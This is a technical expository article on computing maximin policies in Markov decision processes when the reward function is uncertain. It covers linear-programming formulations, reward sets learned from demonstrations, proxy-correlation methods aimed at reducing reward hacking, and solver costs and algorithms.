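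Raising and lowering the return under A now change the guarantee at different rates. A bonus under A adds nothing to the guarantee, because E still limits it to 6/5, but a penalty of ε under A lowers it by 0.6ε. In general, a small increase in the return under a candidate raises the guarantee at a rate equal to that candidate's smallest weight among all worst-case mixtures, and a small decrease lowers it at a rate equal to the largest weight. Designers who want to rely on a weight should therefore compute its range by minimising and then maximising q_k over the dual's optimal solutions, which takes two more linear programs per candidate.

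### Can one reward function replace the set?

The worst-case mixture is a single reward function whose best return equals the maximin value and for which every maximin policy is optimal. But a single reward function cannot always replace the list of candidates. In the robot example, no reward function makes the maximin policy better than all the others. The return under any reward function, not only mixtures of A and B, is linear in b, so if b = 2/5 is optimal, then b = 0 and b = 1 must be optimal too, although they guarantee nothing.

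Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a single reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the original objective, not just to have the same optimal policy. Their reason is that learning algorithms rarely find the optimum in complex environments, so they need correct comparisons between imperfect policies. They prove that if any reward function reproduces the ranking, then some weighted sum of the candidates does. They compare this with Harsanyi's theorem in social choice, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about a group's preferences. For the maximin objective, a single reward function works only if one candidate has the lowest return under every policy.

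Skalse and Abate define the maximin objective as a minimum over expected returns, and for this objective a stationary randomised policy does as well as any policy with memory. Their suggested intuition, that the best policy may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected, therefore doesn't apply. The obstacle is that the minimum of several linear functions is not linear.

If the maximin policy is deterministic, a single reward function can at least pick it out. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some reward function. In the variant where A also pays 4 at Site, candidate B alone makes leaving at once the only optimal policy. The single reward function can still rank the other policies differently than the maximin criterion does, and its optimal policy may no longer be the maximin policy if the start distribution or the transition probabilities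 change. The designers would then have to solve the linear program again with all the candidates.

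## What if the candidate reward functions form a polytope or another convex set?

Designers often know limits on the reward function rather than a list of candidates. They may be sure that the penalty for a minute of delay is between 1 and 5, or that an expert they watched came close to the best possible return. Infinitely many reward functions fit either description, so a program with one inequality per candidate would need infinitely many inequalities. A small program usually exists anyway, because a policy's return is linear in the reward function.

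### A list and its convex hull

Adding every weighted average of the candidates to a finite list lets the opponent mix the candidates, but it doesn't change any policy's guarantee, so the maximin policy stays the same. For the robot, the enlarged set contains the reward functions that give w_1 for each step of staying and w_2 for each step at Site, with w_1, w_2 ≥ 0 and 3w_1 + w_2 = 3. Its endpoints are candidate A, at (1, 0), and candidate B, at (0, 3), and for any policy at least one of them is a worst case.

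A reward polytope is a set of reward functions that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. If it is bounded, it is the convex hull of its corners, so designers could list the corners as candidates and solve the program for a finite list. (The equivalence assumes an agent that does not see its rewards. Grand-Clément points out that an agent that does see them can learn which item on a list it faces, and proves that this stops helping once the set is convex.)

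Listing the corners can be impractical, though. Suppose that 20 entries of the reward table may each fall short of their normal value by up to 1, and that the total shortfall is at most 10. These limits amount to 41 inequalities, but the polytope they define has 616,666 corners, one for each way of lowering at most ten entries by the full amount.

### One linear program for a reward polytope

Duality avoids the corners. Write the polytope as the set of reward functions r with Cr ≥ u, where C has one row per inequality. For a fixed occupancy measure μ, the opponent looks for the r in this set that makes Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) as small as possible. Now choose a multiplier y_i ≥ 0 for each inequality so that the multiplied rows add up to μ, that is, Cᵀy = μ. Then for every r in the set

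Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) = y · (Cr) ≥ y · u.

Each such y proves a lower bound on the return, and by linear programming duality the best of these bounds equals the opponent's minimum. The opponent's minimisation has become a maximisation over y, which merges with the designers' maximisation over μ:

maximise u · y subject to Cᵀy = μ, Fμ = p_0, and μ, y ≥ 0.

This is the linear program that Grand-Clément's notes describe for polytopes. It has one new unknown per inequality and one new equation per entry of the reward table. In the example with 20 uncertain entries, the worst loss is the smallest value of 10λ + Σ z_i subject to λ, z_i ≥ 0 and λ + z_i ≥ μ_i for each entry i. This adds 21 unknowns to the program instead of 616,666 rows.

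For the robot, take the polytope w_1, w_2 ≥ 0 and 3w_1 + w_2 ≥ 3. It contains the hull of A and B, along with higher rewards that an opponent never uses. With leave entry b, the opponent minimises the return (2 − 2b)w_1 + b w_2. Multiplying the inequality by y ≥ 0 gives 3y w_1 + y w_2 ≥ 3y. If 3y ≤ 2 − 2b and y ≤ b, the left side is at most the return, so the return is at least 3y. The full program therefore maximises 3y under those two conditions. Both hold with equality at b = y = 2/5, and the guarantee is again 6/5. A solver also returns multipliers for the two conditions, here 3/5 and 6/5. These are the w_1 and w_2 of the worst-case reward function, which is the same mixture of 3/5 A and 2/5 B as before.

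The list of inequalities has to be complete. If the designers forget w_1 ≥ 0, the opponent can lower w_1 without limit while raising w_2 three times as fast, and every policy with b below 2/5 has a guarantee of minus infinity. If they also forget w_2 ≥ 0, only the policy with b = 2/5 has a finite guarantee.

Many reward tables are built from a few features, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, so they have far fewer unknowns than entries. The reward is then r(s, a) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(s, a), where the features φ_j are known and only the k weights w_j are uncertain. A policy's return is Σ_j w_j Ψ_j, where Ψ_j is its discounted total of feature j. The opponent chooses k numbers, so the dual needs only k new equations. The feature totals of any policy are a weighted average of those of at most k + 1 deterministic policies. It therefore suffices to choose at random among that many deterministic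 policies at the start, however many corners the set of weights has.

### Reward sets learned from demonstrations

Huang and colleagues require the rewards to make an expert's return within ε of the best possible. This amounts to one inequality for each policy the expert might have followed instead, and there are exponentially many deterministic policies.

A few extra unknowns replace them all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use numbers v(s) that satisfy the Bellman inequalities for r. As in the dual program, the smallest possible Σ p_0(s) v(s) is the best return under r. So the expert, with occupancy measure μ_E, is within ε of the best if and only if some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and

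Σ_s p_0(s) v(s) ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ_E(s, a) r(s, a) + ε.

The set is now a polytope with one inequality per state-action pair and one per expert. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking all the rewards would make any expert look nearly optimal.

Their paper stops at the set, but the recipe above turns it into a maximin program: maximise m − ελ subject to Fμ = p_0, Fx = λp_0, and

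μ(s, a) + x(s, a) ≥ λ μ_E(s, a) + m for every state s and action a,

with μ, x and λ nonnegative. If λ is positive, x/λ satisfies the flow constraints, so it is the occupancy measure of a rival policy to the expert's. The multiplier λ measures how much the demonstration matters to the guarantee.

Sometimes a demonstration doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose the robot watches an expert who leaves at once and is within ε = 1/2 of the best. This rules out every reward function that puts more than half of the total on staying. But the maximin policy still has b = 2/3 and guarantees 2/3, as it would without the expert, and λ = 0. This is because the constant reward function gives a reward of 1/3 for each of staying, leaving and being at Site. Every policy gets 2/3 under it, so every expert is optimal and no demonstration can rule it out. The guarantee therefore can't exceed 2/3. If the expert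 is known to be exactly optimal, the guarantee is still 2/3, but every policy with b from 2/3 to 1 achieves it, including copying the expert.

Kim and colleagues treat such uninformative reward functions as the main weakness of the approach, so they pick the reward function in the set that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. This is a reasonable way to recover one plausible reward function, but it no longer considers the worst case over the set.

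They mainly study what can be learned from several imperfect demonstrators together. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε_k on how far its return falls short of the optimum, and the set contains the reward functions consistent with all the demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is below α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. This is because the earlier demonstrators achieve the maximum return under the reward function that equals 1/N on each of those N pairs and 0 elsewhere, while the new one falls short by α/N and so rules that function out.

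This means no demonstrator has to be good overall. In one experiment, a 20 by 20 grid contained 20 shortcuts, and each simulated demonstrator knew only one of them. Under the recovered reward function, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best return by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Another experiment used a reward model trained on top of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five demonstrators who could each handle one of five arithmetic tools. With all five, the reward model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

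These results depend on each ε_k not being set too low, because the set can exclude the true reward function if a demonstrator is worse than declared. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as tuning parameters, starting with mild values and tightening them gradually.

### How Huang and colleagues solved the problem in 2018

The algorithms of Huang and colleagues represent the reward set implicitly, through a separation oracle. This subroutine takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to a set or returns a linear inequality that the whole set satisfies and the point does not. To test a weight vector w, the oracle solves the ordinary MDP with those weights. If the best policy beats the expert by more than ε, the oracle rejects w by returning the inequality that compares the expert with that policy.

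A second oracle tests whether some policy attains a given list of feature totals. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver showed that an algorithm that quickly maximises linear functions over a polytope can be used to build a separation oracle for it. Maximising a weighted sum of feature totals means solving an MDP, so this second oracle needs only an MDP solver. With both oracles, the ellipsoid method solves the maximin problem exactly in polynomial time. It encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid, queries the oracles at the centre, discards the part that the returned inequality excludes, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The final policy randomises once, at the start, among policies that the MDP solver produced along the way.

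This method is slow, because each query to the second oracle runs an ellipsoid method of its own. The authors therefore proposed a simpler algorithm based on follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method for making repeated decisions against an opponent:

1. The agent computes the best policy for the sum of all the opponent's past weight vectors, plus a small random vector.
2. The opponent picks the worst weights in the set for the sum of the agent's past feature totals, also with a random vector added.
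3. After T rounds, the agent draws one of its T policies at random and follows it.

With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, this mixture's guarantee is within k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T of the maximin value, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

The bound is very loose in practice. On a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. For those numbers and ξ = 0.05, the theorem allows an error of about 450, which is more than any return the agent could earn. So the theorem doesn't show that the policy was near the maximin value, and the evidence for that is that the policy stopped changing.

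In the main gridworld test, the four familiar terrains gave rewards between −0.5 and 0 per step, the goal gave 10, γ was 0.95 and ε was 0.5. The algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds, and the policies from the second half were averaged. The baseline agent knew the four familiar rewards and guessed the fifth at random between −1 and 0. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the unknown terrain, while the baseline often crossed it. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maximin agent stayed farther from the unknown terrain but still entered it occasionally. The baseline is weak, since nobody would sensibly deploy an agent with a random reward for an unknown hazard.

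The continuous test was the balancing task with two unfamiliar blocks. The agent earned 1 for each step it kept the pole up. The first expert had learned where the left-hand block gave a reward of −2 per step, and averaged more than 450 per episode. The second had learned where the right-hand block gave +2 per step, and averaged more than 1,000. The agent saw only the experts' behaviour. An approximate learning method replaced the exact MDP solver, so the oracle could wrongly accept some weights, and the accepted set might not be convex. The paper proves that the perturbed-leader algorithm tolerates this if the solver's errors are small enough, but does not check whether they were in this test.

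For a small environment with known transitions, the single linear program is now the simpler choice. The expert's 10 by 10 grid and the agent's 50 by 50 grid, with four moves per cell, together need about 10,400 visit counts. The oracle approach is still useful for problems like the balancing task, where the agent has a learning algorithm but no table of transitions.

### A ball of rewards around a nominal one

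Designers may roughly trust one reward function, the nominal reward r_0, but want protection against errors of limited size. The true reward is then r_0 + δ, where the size of δ is at most α. The return is Σ μ r_0 + Σ μ δ, and the opponent chooses the δ that minimizes Σ μ δ.

How much damage this does depends on how the designers measure size. With the p-norm, (Σ|δ(s, a)|^p)^(1/p), Hölder's inequality limits the damage to α times the q-norm of μ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ reaches the limit. The guarantee is therefore

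Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) r_0(s, a) − α‖μ‖_q.

*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula and the worst reward function, r_0 − α(μ/‖μ‖_q)^(q−1). For p between 1 and infinity, this function lowers the reward most for the state-action pairs that the policy visits most often, so a robust policy spreads its visits.

The same reasoning applies to any convex set around r_0. The opponent's damage is the maximum of many linear functions of μ, so it is convex in μ. Maximising the nominal return minus this damage over the occupancy polytope is therefore a convex program, so every local optimum is global.

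Suppose the robot's nominal reward is 1 for each step it stays and 3 for each step at Site. The nominal return is 2 + b, so without protection the robot leaves at once. For α = 2, the best policies are as follows.

| How the size of an error is measured | Penalty | Best b | Chance of leaving at each step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all entries (p = 1) | 2 × largest visit count | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
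| Euclidean distance (p = 2) | 2 × Euclidean length of μ | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Largest change in any entry (p = ∞) | 2 × sum of visit counts | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row the opponent lowers every entry by 2. The visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty is the same for every policy and the robot chooses the same policy as it would with no uncertainty. For p = 1 the program is still linear, with one extra unknown for the largest visit count.

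Choosing a norm adds assumptions that are easy to miss. Suppose the designers describe Site as two identical rooms that the robot visits equally often. The task is the same, but the Euclidean penalty for leaving at once falls from 2.83 to 2.45, because an opponent with the same budget must now lower two entries instead of one. The plain ball also lets the opponent change rewards that the designers know exactly, such as the zero for leaving. Gadot and colleagues note that their results extend to weighted norms, which can make changes to entries the designers know well use more of the opponent's budget.

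The set of candidate rewards is a ball over the whole reward table because the usual alternative, a separate limit for each state, lets the opponent choose the worst reward in every state at once, which can make the agent overcautious.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Liu and colleagues take as candidates the reward functions that have a given correlation c with a proxy over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. Let d(s, a) and d_ref(s, a) be the normalised visit frequencies they use, which are the shares of discounted time that the agent's policy and the reference policy spend on each state-action pair (s, a).

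Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under d_ref, and call the result h. Rescale the true reward in the same way. A true reward with correlation c must then have the form

c·h + √(1 − c²)·g,

where g also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with h. The opponent can choose only g. The agent's average of g depends on how its time shares differ from those of the reference policy. The usual measure of that difference is the chi-square divergence,

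χ² = Σ (d(s, a) − d_ref(s, a))² / d_ref(s, a).

Part of the difference is in the direction of h, where g has no influence. Write H for the agent's average of h. Removing that part leaves χ² − H², and the opponent points g directly against what remains. The worst-case return is

c·H − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − H²).

Liu and colleagues prove that this expression is a lower bound on the agent's true improvement over the reference policy if the true reward has correlation c with the proxy and the agent does only things that the reference policy also does. The bound is in standard deviations of the true reward, and a guarantee of 0 means doing as well as the reference policy.

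The set of possible g is not convex, because a standard deviation of exactly 1 restricts g to the surface of a sphere. Liu and colleagues therefore give a separate proof that they have found the opponent's true minimum. The convex hull argument leads to the same conclusion, since filling in the sphere doesn't change the minimum of a linear function. The filled-in set is a ball of rewards centred on c·h, and for a small known environment the maximin problem is a convex program.

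The robot example shows how c controls caution. Suppose the reference policy leaves Home with probability 1/3 at each step, which gives it b = 1/2, and the proxy is candidate B. For general b, the formula gives χ² = (2b − 1)² and H = (2b − 1)/√3. If c is above √(2/3), about 0.82, the robot should leave at once. At c = 0.9 this guarantees an improvement of 0.16 standard deviations per step. If c is below that threshold, every departure from the reference policy has a negative guarantee, so the robot should copy that policy.

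The earlier method in this line of work is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan published in 2025. It maximises H − √(1 − c²)·√χ², in the same units. This objective is positive exactly when the worst-case return is positive, because both conditions reduce to H > √((1 − c²)χ²). So the two methods agree on which policies are certain to beat the reference policy, and differ only in which of those policies they choose.

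If g can take any shape, the worst-case reward can be absurd. Liu and colleagues' second version requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. From the worst weights, designers can see which features a policy is most vulnerable to. To get a closed-form solution, Liu and colleagues transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and require nonnegative weights on the transformed features instead. This is a different constraint, so the computed worst case may be a reward function that the designers meant to exclude, or may miss one that they meant to include.

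### Five environments

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with ORPO in environments where earlier work had found reward hacking. Agents trained only on the proxy.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Correlation used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars merging onto a highway | Speed, gentle acceleration, distance between cars | Commute time replaces speed | 0.3 |
| Choosing lockdown levels in a pandemic | Infections, low restrictions, gradual changes | Adds political cost | 0.7 |
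| Insulin doses for a simulated patient | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk | 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes watered, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Tomatoes watered | 0.4 |
| Language model answering prompts | Score from a 70-million-parameter reward model | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.4 |

The general version had a higher worst-case return than the feature-based version, but a lower return under the worst feature weights. Their lead over ORPO on these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors trained both versions on the same quantities that the tests measure. The authors also chose each c to give the best worst-case return, so the values in the last column are not measured correlations. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose c.

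Two other comparisons are more independent. On the true reward, the new policies were competitive with the baselines but not clearly better. The other comparison, in the traffic and pandemic environments, used 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlations, including weights on features absent from training. The max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The feature-based version was best at some correlations, such as about 0.3 in traffic, but did less well in the worst-case test when the true reward used features missing from its training. The gaps between methods narrowed as the correlation fell, as one would expect, since a weak proxy gives any method little information about the true reward.

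Some of the gain came from better estimation. All these methods need the ratio d/d_ref, which they estimate by training a neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The original ORPO trained this network too little. When Liu and colleagues trained it fully and changed nothing else, ORPO's worst-case returns improved and it spent much less time in situations the reference policy never visits. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

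### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation doesn't limit rewards where d_ref(s, a) = 0, so the maximin policy can be extremely cautious. Suppose the robot's reference policy always leaves at once. Any policy that ever stays at Home then has a worst-case return of minus infinity, so the only safe choice is to copy the reference policy, even if the true reward is 100 for each step of staying.

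If applied strictly, this rule would make every policy that takes even one new action equally bad, and comparing methods would be meaningless. Liu and colleagues therefore assign a fixed minimum reward to unvisited pairs in the tomato environment. In the continuous environments, they leave steps at unvisited pairs out of the worst-case return and separately report how much time each policy spends on them, so the worst cases reported there exclude the situations in which the assumption gives no protection.

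Finding those situations is difficult too. In continuous environments, the paper counts a step as unvisited when the neural network's output diverges to infinity. It reports no such steps in the pandemic and insulin environments, but says the network may have missed rare events.

Designers can close the gap by adding a lower limit on every reward. The set of candidates stays convex if they have already replaced the sphere with the solid ball. The limit determines how much the agent may explore beyond the reference policy, but designers can't work out what it should be from that policy's data.

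## How does the cost of solving the program grow?

With a finite list of K candidate reward functions, the linear program has |S||A| + 1 unknowns and |S| + K constraints besides nonnegativity, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A new candidate adds one row, while a new state adds one row and |A| columns. The number of states also grows quickly, because each state must include everything that affects what happens next. A robot on a 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 states, and adding a battery with 20 charge levels raises that to 200,000.

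### Sparse flow constraints and dense rewards

Solvers store and multiply only the nonzero coefficients, so their number often matters more than the number of rows. One of the sensor-avoidance problems of McMahan and colleagues has a grid of 135 by 113 cells and 16 directions of movement, which makes 15,255 states and 244,080 visit counts. Each move leads to one known cell, so each visit count appears in only two flow equations, one for the cell the robot leaves and one for the cell it enters. The flow constraints therefore have about 490,000 nonzero coefficients, compared with 3.7 billion if every move could end in any cell.

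Each candidate adds only one reward row, but these rows are dense because every candidate penalizes every move. With 92 candidates, they hold 22 million coefficients, 46 times as many as the flow constraints, so they can take up a lot of memory. The candidates differ only in the cells that a sensor can see, so the program can collect the movement penalty in one extra unknown, defined by a single dense equation. This saves memory because each candidate's row then needs entries only for the cells in view.

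### Is the program solvable in polynomial time?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if doubling the size of the input multiplies the work by at most a fixed factor. Belomestny and colleagues note that linear programming solves a known MDP in polynomial time if all its numbers are rational. The maximin program adds only K rows and one column, so it can also be solved in polynomial time.

"Size" here includes the number of digits. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the classical algorithms may perform more operations, as well as longer ones, when the numbers have more bits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of rows and columns. Zhong and Ye (2026) report in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that Ye found such algorithms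 in 2005 and 2011 for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Those results are for a single reward function. With one state and K candidate reward functions, the maximin program can be any matrix game, and γ only scales the payoffs, so fixing γ does not make it easier.

OpenAI settled the question for all linear programs on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes this algorithm and a second result from the same day, which concerns the simplex method. That method walks from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. The second result shows that the shortest such walk can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the program, so no simplex method that visits only exact corners is fast on every program.

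This matters little in practice. Huiberts estimates that the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and points out that real implementations perturb the numbers slightly, which provably makes the method polynomial. The occupancy polytope alone never has this problem, because any deterministic policy can be turned into any other in at most |S| steps by changing the action in one state at a time. The constraints for the candidate rewards add new vertices to the polytope, so this argument does not cover the full maximin program.

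### A discount factor close to 1

The discount factor γ doesn't change the size of the program, but it changes how long many methods take. Value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, starts with a guess for the value of every state. In each sweep, it replaces every value with the maximum, over actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With rewards between 0 and 1, Belomestny and colleagues bound the error after k sweeps by γᵏ/(1 − γ). This bound falls to 1% of the largest possible return after 44 sweeps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can need exponentially many rounds on some MDPs when γ is not fixed in advance, as Zhong and Ye note.

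General linear programming solvers have a related difficulty, because they satisfy the flow equations only up to a tolerance. If the errors add up to e, the argument that proved the ratio formula shows that the reported return can differ from the policy's actual return by e/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. A tolerance that is tight enough at γ = 0.9 can therefore be a hundred times too loose at γ = 0.999.

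### Solving one MDP at a time

Designers could also solve K separate MDPs, one per candidate. The lowest of the K optimal returns is an upper bound on the maximin value. For the robot, the bound is 2 and the maximin value is 6/5. However, the K solutions don't include a maximin policy.

Still, ordinary MDP solvers are much faster than general linear programming solvers, and the maximin program is an ordinary MDP apart from K rows. McMahan and colleagues use this in their single-oracle algorithm, where the oracle is any subroutine that solves an ordinary MDP. The algorithm applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting certain linear programs into a large easy part and a small hard one. In terms of rewards, it works as follows.

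1. Choose any weights q on the candidates and start with an empty list of policies.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP with the mixed reward r_q. Add the best policy to the list, with its K returns.
3. Solve a small linear program to find the mixture of the listed policies with the highest guarantee. Its dual gives new weights q on the candidates.
4. Return to step 2, unless the bounds below are close enough.

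The best return in step 2 is an upper bound on the maximin value, as it is for any weights. Step 3 gives a lower bound, since the mixture it finds really has that guarantee. The lower bound never falls, because the list only grows. The upper bound from a new round can be worse than an earlier one, so the algorithm keeps the best so far. For the robot, starting with equal weights:

| Round | Weights on A and B | Best policy for the mixed reward | Best return | Upper bound so far | Lower bound |
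|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | Leave at once | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | Always stay | 2 | 3/2 | 6/5 |
| 3 | 3/5, 2/5 | Either | 6/5 | 6/5 | 6/5 |

After round 1 the list contains only leaving at once, which earns nothing under A, so all the weight moves to A. After round 2 the small program can mix the two policies, and it assigns probability 0.4 to leaving at once and 0.6 to always staying. Picking one of the two at the start with these probabilities is equivalent to leaving with probability 1/4 at each step. This mixture already guarantees 6/5, but the algorithm needs round 3 to prove that no policy guarantees more.

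The program in step 3 has one unknown per listed policy, plus one for the guarantee, and one inequality per candidate, however many states the MDP has. In the worst case the list could grow to include every deterministic policy, so the running time is finite but possibly exponential, as McMahan (2006) acknowledges in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*. A designer who stops early still has a policy with a known guarantee, and knows from the bounds how much better any other policy could be.

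### Generating candidates on demand

The single-oracle algorithm still handles every candidate in every round. Suppose an adversary may place two sensors among 100 locations, and a cell costs the same whether one sensor or both can see it. The cost function for a pair is then not the sum of the two sensors' cost functions, so each of the 4,950 pairs is a separate candidate. On the largest grid of McMahan and colleagues, 269 by 226 cells, 32 cost functions take about 236 megabytes, so 4,950 would take about 36 gigabytes.

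Their double-oracle algorithm starts with a list of one policy and a list of one candidate. In each round, it solves the small game between the listed policies and the listed candidates, then adds the best policy against the current mixture of candidates and the worst candidate for the current mixture of policies. The bounds work as before, except that the lower bound is now the current policy mixture's lowest return over all the candidates, listed or not.

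Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always staying and candidate A. This start is misleading because always staying is the best policy against A, with a return of 2. The worst candidate for that policy is B, with a return of 0, so the bounds are 2 and 0, and B joins the list. The solution of the small game now puts all its weight on B, and the best policy against B is leaving at once. The third round includes both policies and both candidates, and both bounds are 6/5. If the designers' list also included candidate D, which pays 1 at every step, the algorithm would never add it, because D is never the worst candidate.

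One can find the worst candidate by computing the policy's return under each and taking the lowest. This requires evaluating every candidate, but not putting every candidate in the linear program. If the rewards are given as a polytope, there is no list, and one finds the worst reward function by solving a linear program over the polytope.

Fictitious play is a simpler related method in which each side repeatedly plays its best response to the average of the other side's past choices. It never solves a linear program, and its averages converge to a saddle point, but McMahan found it much slower on some problems. On a simplified version of Texas Hold'em poker, an extended double-oracle algorithm found tighter bounds in under 6 minutes than fictitious play found in 2 hours. On simplified Rhode Island Hold'em, a smaller poker game, the extended algorithm took 130 minutes to find a solution that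 took CPLEX, a commercial linear programming solver, 110 hours. But CPLEX was the fastest method on the smallest poker problem, which had about 10,000 unknowns per player, so decomposition helps mainly when the program is large.

### Timings from 2003

McMahan and colleagues timed the robot problems on a computer with a 1 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. They solved the full program with CPLEX. The double-oracle algorithm used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as its MDP solver, which is possible because the robot's moves are deterministic. The times in the table are averages over five runs.

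| Grid | Candidates | Full program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | Not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | Not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

In the first two rows, using ten times as many candidates less than doubled the time to solve the full program. Adding states increased the time far more. With 32 candidates, the 135 by 113 grid has about 6 times as many cells as the smallest grid and took 22 times as long. The double-oracle algorithm took about 22 times as long with 25 times as many cells.

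The largest gaps overstate the double-oracle algorithm's advantage, because CPLEX was running low on memory on the three middle problems. On the smallest grid, where memory was probably not an issue, the double-oracle algorithm was still 12 to 30 times faster than CPLEX. It was also faster than the single-oracle algorithm on every problem, especially when there were many candidates.

In the table, each round with 92 candidates on the 135 by 113 grid took about 0.6 seconds, nearly all of it for one shortest-path calculation. The double-oracle algorithm needed 30 of these calculations to find the maximin policy, whereas solving the 92 MDPs separately would need 92 and take about 50 seconds. These test cases are favourable, though, because shortest-path problems are easier to solve than MDPs with random moves.

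### What present solvers do differently

Computers and solvers have both changed since 2003. One important change is that first-order methods now run on graphics processors (GPUs). These methods are easy to divide among thousands of processors because they only multiply the coefficient matrix by a vector, whereas the simplex method and interior-point methods are hard to divide because they solve systems of linear equations at every step.

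The best-known first-order method for linear programs is PDLP, which has a GPU version called cuPDLP. *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) describes how it treats a linear program as a saddle-point problem and takes small gradient steps for each side in turn. In the maximin program, one side holds the visit counts and t, the lowest return across the candidate rewards. The other holds the state values v(s) and the weights on the candidates. The algorithm therefore directly solves the game between the policy and the opponent.

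The 269 by 226 grid with 32 candidates has about 970,000 unknowns, 61,000 rows and 33 million nonzero coefficients. These take less than a gigabyte, which fits easily on a current GPU. Lu and Yang (2025) compare cuPDLP with industrial solvers in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* and emphasise how well it scales. Newer GPU solvers are similar to it and to each other. Two of them, HPR-LP and cuPDLPx, have equivalent base algorithms, according to *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025).

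The dense reward rows of maximin programs slow such methods down, as does a discount factor near 1. Dense rows force small steps because the theory requires a step size below 1 divided by the norm of the coefficient matrix, and that norm is at least the length of the longest row. A reward row with 970,000 entries of size 1 or more has a length of at least about 985, so the step size would have to be below about 0.001. Solvers therefore rescale rows and columns first, which is called preconditioning.

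First-order methods also stop at approximate solutions, but designers can check these with the same two bounds. The lower bound is the lowest return, across the candidate rewards, of the policy computed from the visit counts. To get the upper bound, designers set any negative weights on the candidates to zero, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and solve one ordinary MDP with the weighted reward.

### When there are too many states to list

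A warehouse with 20 robots on 100 cells has up to 10⁴⁰ states, and no computer can store a visit count for each. The usual remedy is to describe states by a small number d of features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and require the dual program's values to be weighted sums of these features. Neu and Okolo (2022), in *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization*, trace the idea to Schweitzer and Seidmann in 1985 and credit de Farias and Van Roy with popularising it in 2003.

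The dual then has d + K unknowns. Restricting the choices in a minimisation cannot lower its value, so the dual still gives an upper bound on the maximin value. The error in this bound is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if a constant is one of the features and some weighted sum of features is within ε of the exact dual solution v in every state. This is because adding the constant ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) to the weighted sum makes it satisfy all the Bellman inequalities, and the result exceeds v by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the error could be as large as 20.

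In terms of visit counts, the approximation replaces the |S| flow equations with d weighted sums of them. The result is an approximate occupancy measure, which may not belong to any policy. For example, if the robot's only feature is a constant, the visit counts need only add up to 2. The optimal solution is then 3/2 for staying, 0 for leaving and 1/2 for Site, with a value of 3/2. But the ratio formula converts these counts into a policy that never leaves Home and guarantees nothing. The value of an approximate program is therefore not a guarantee for the policy derived from it.

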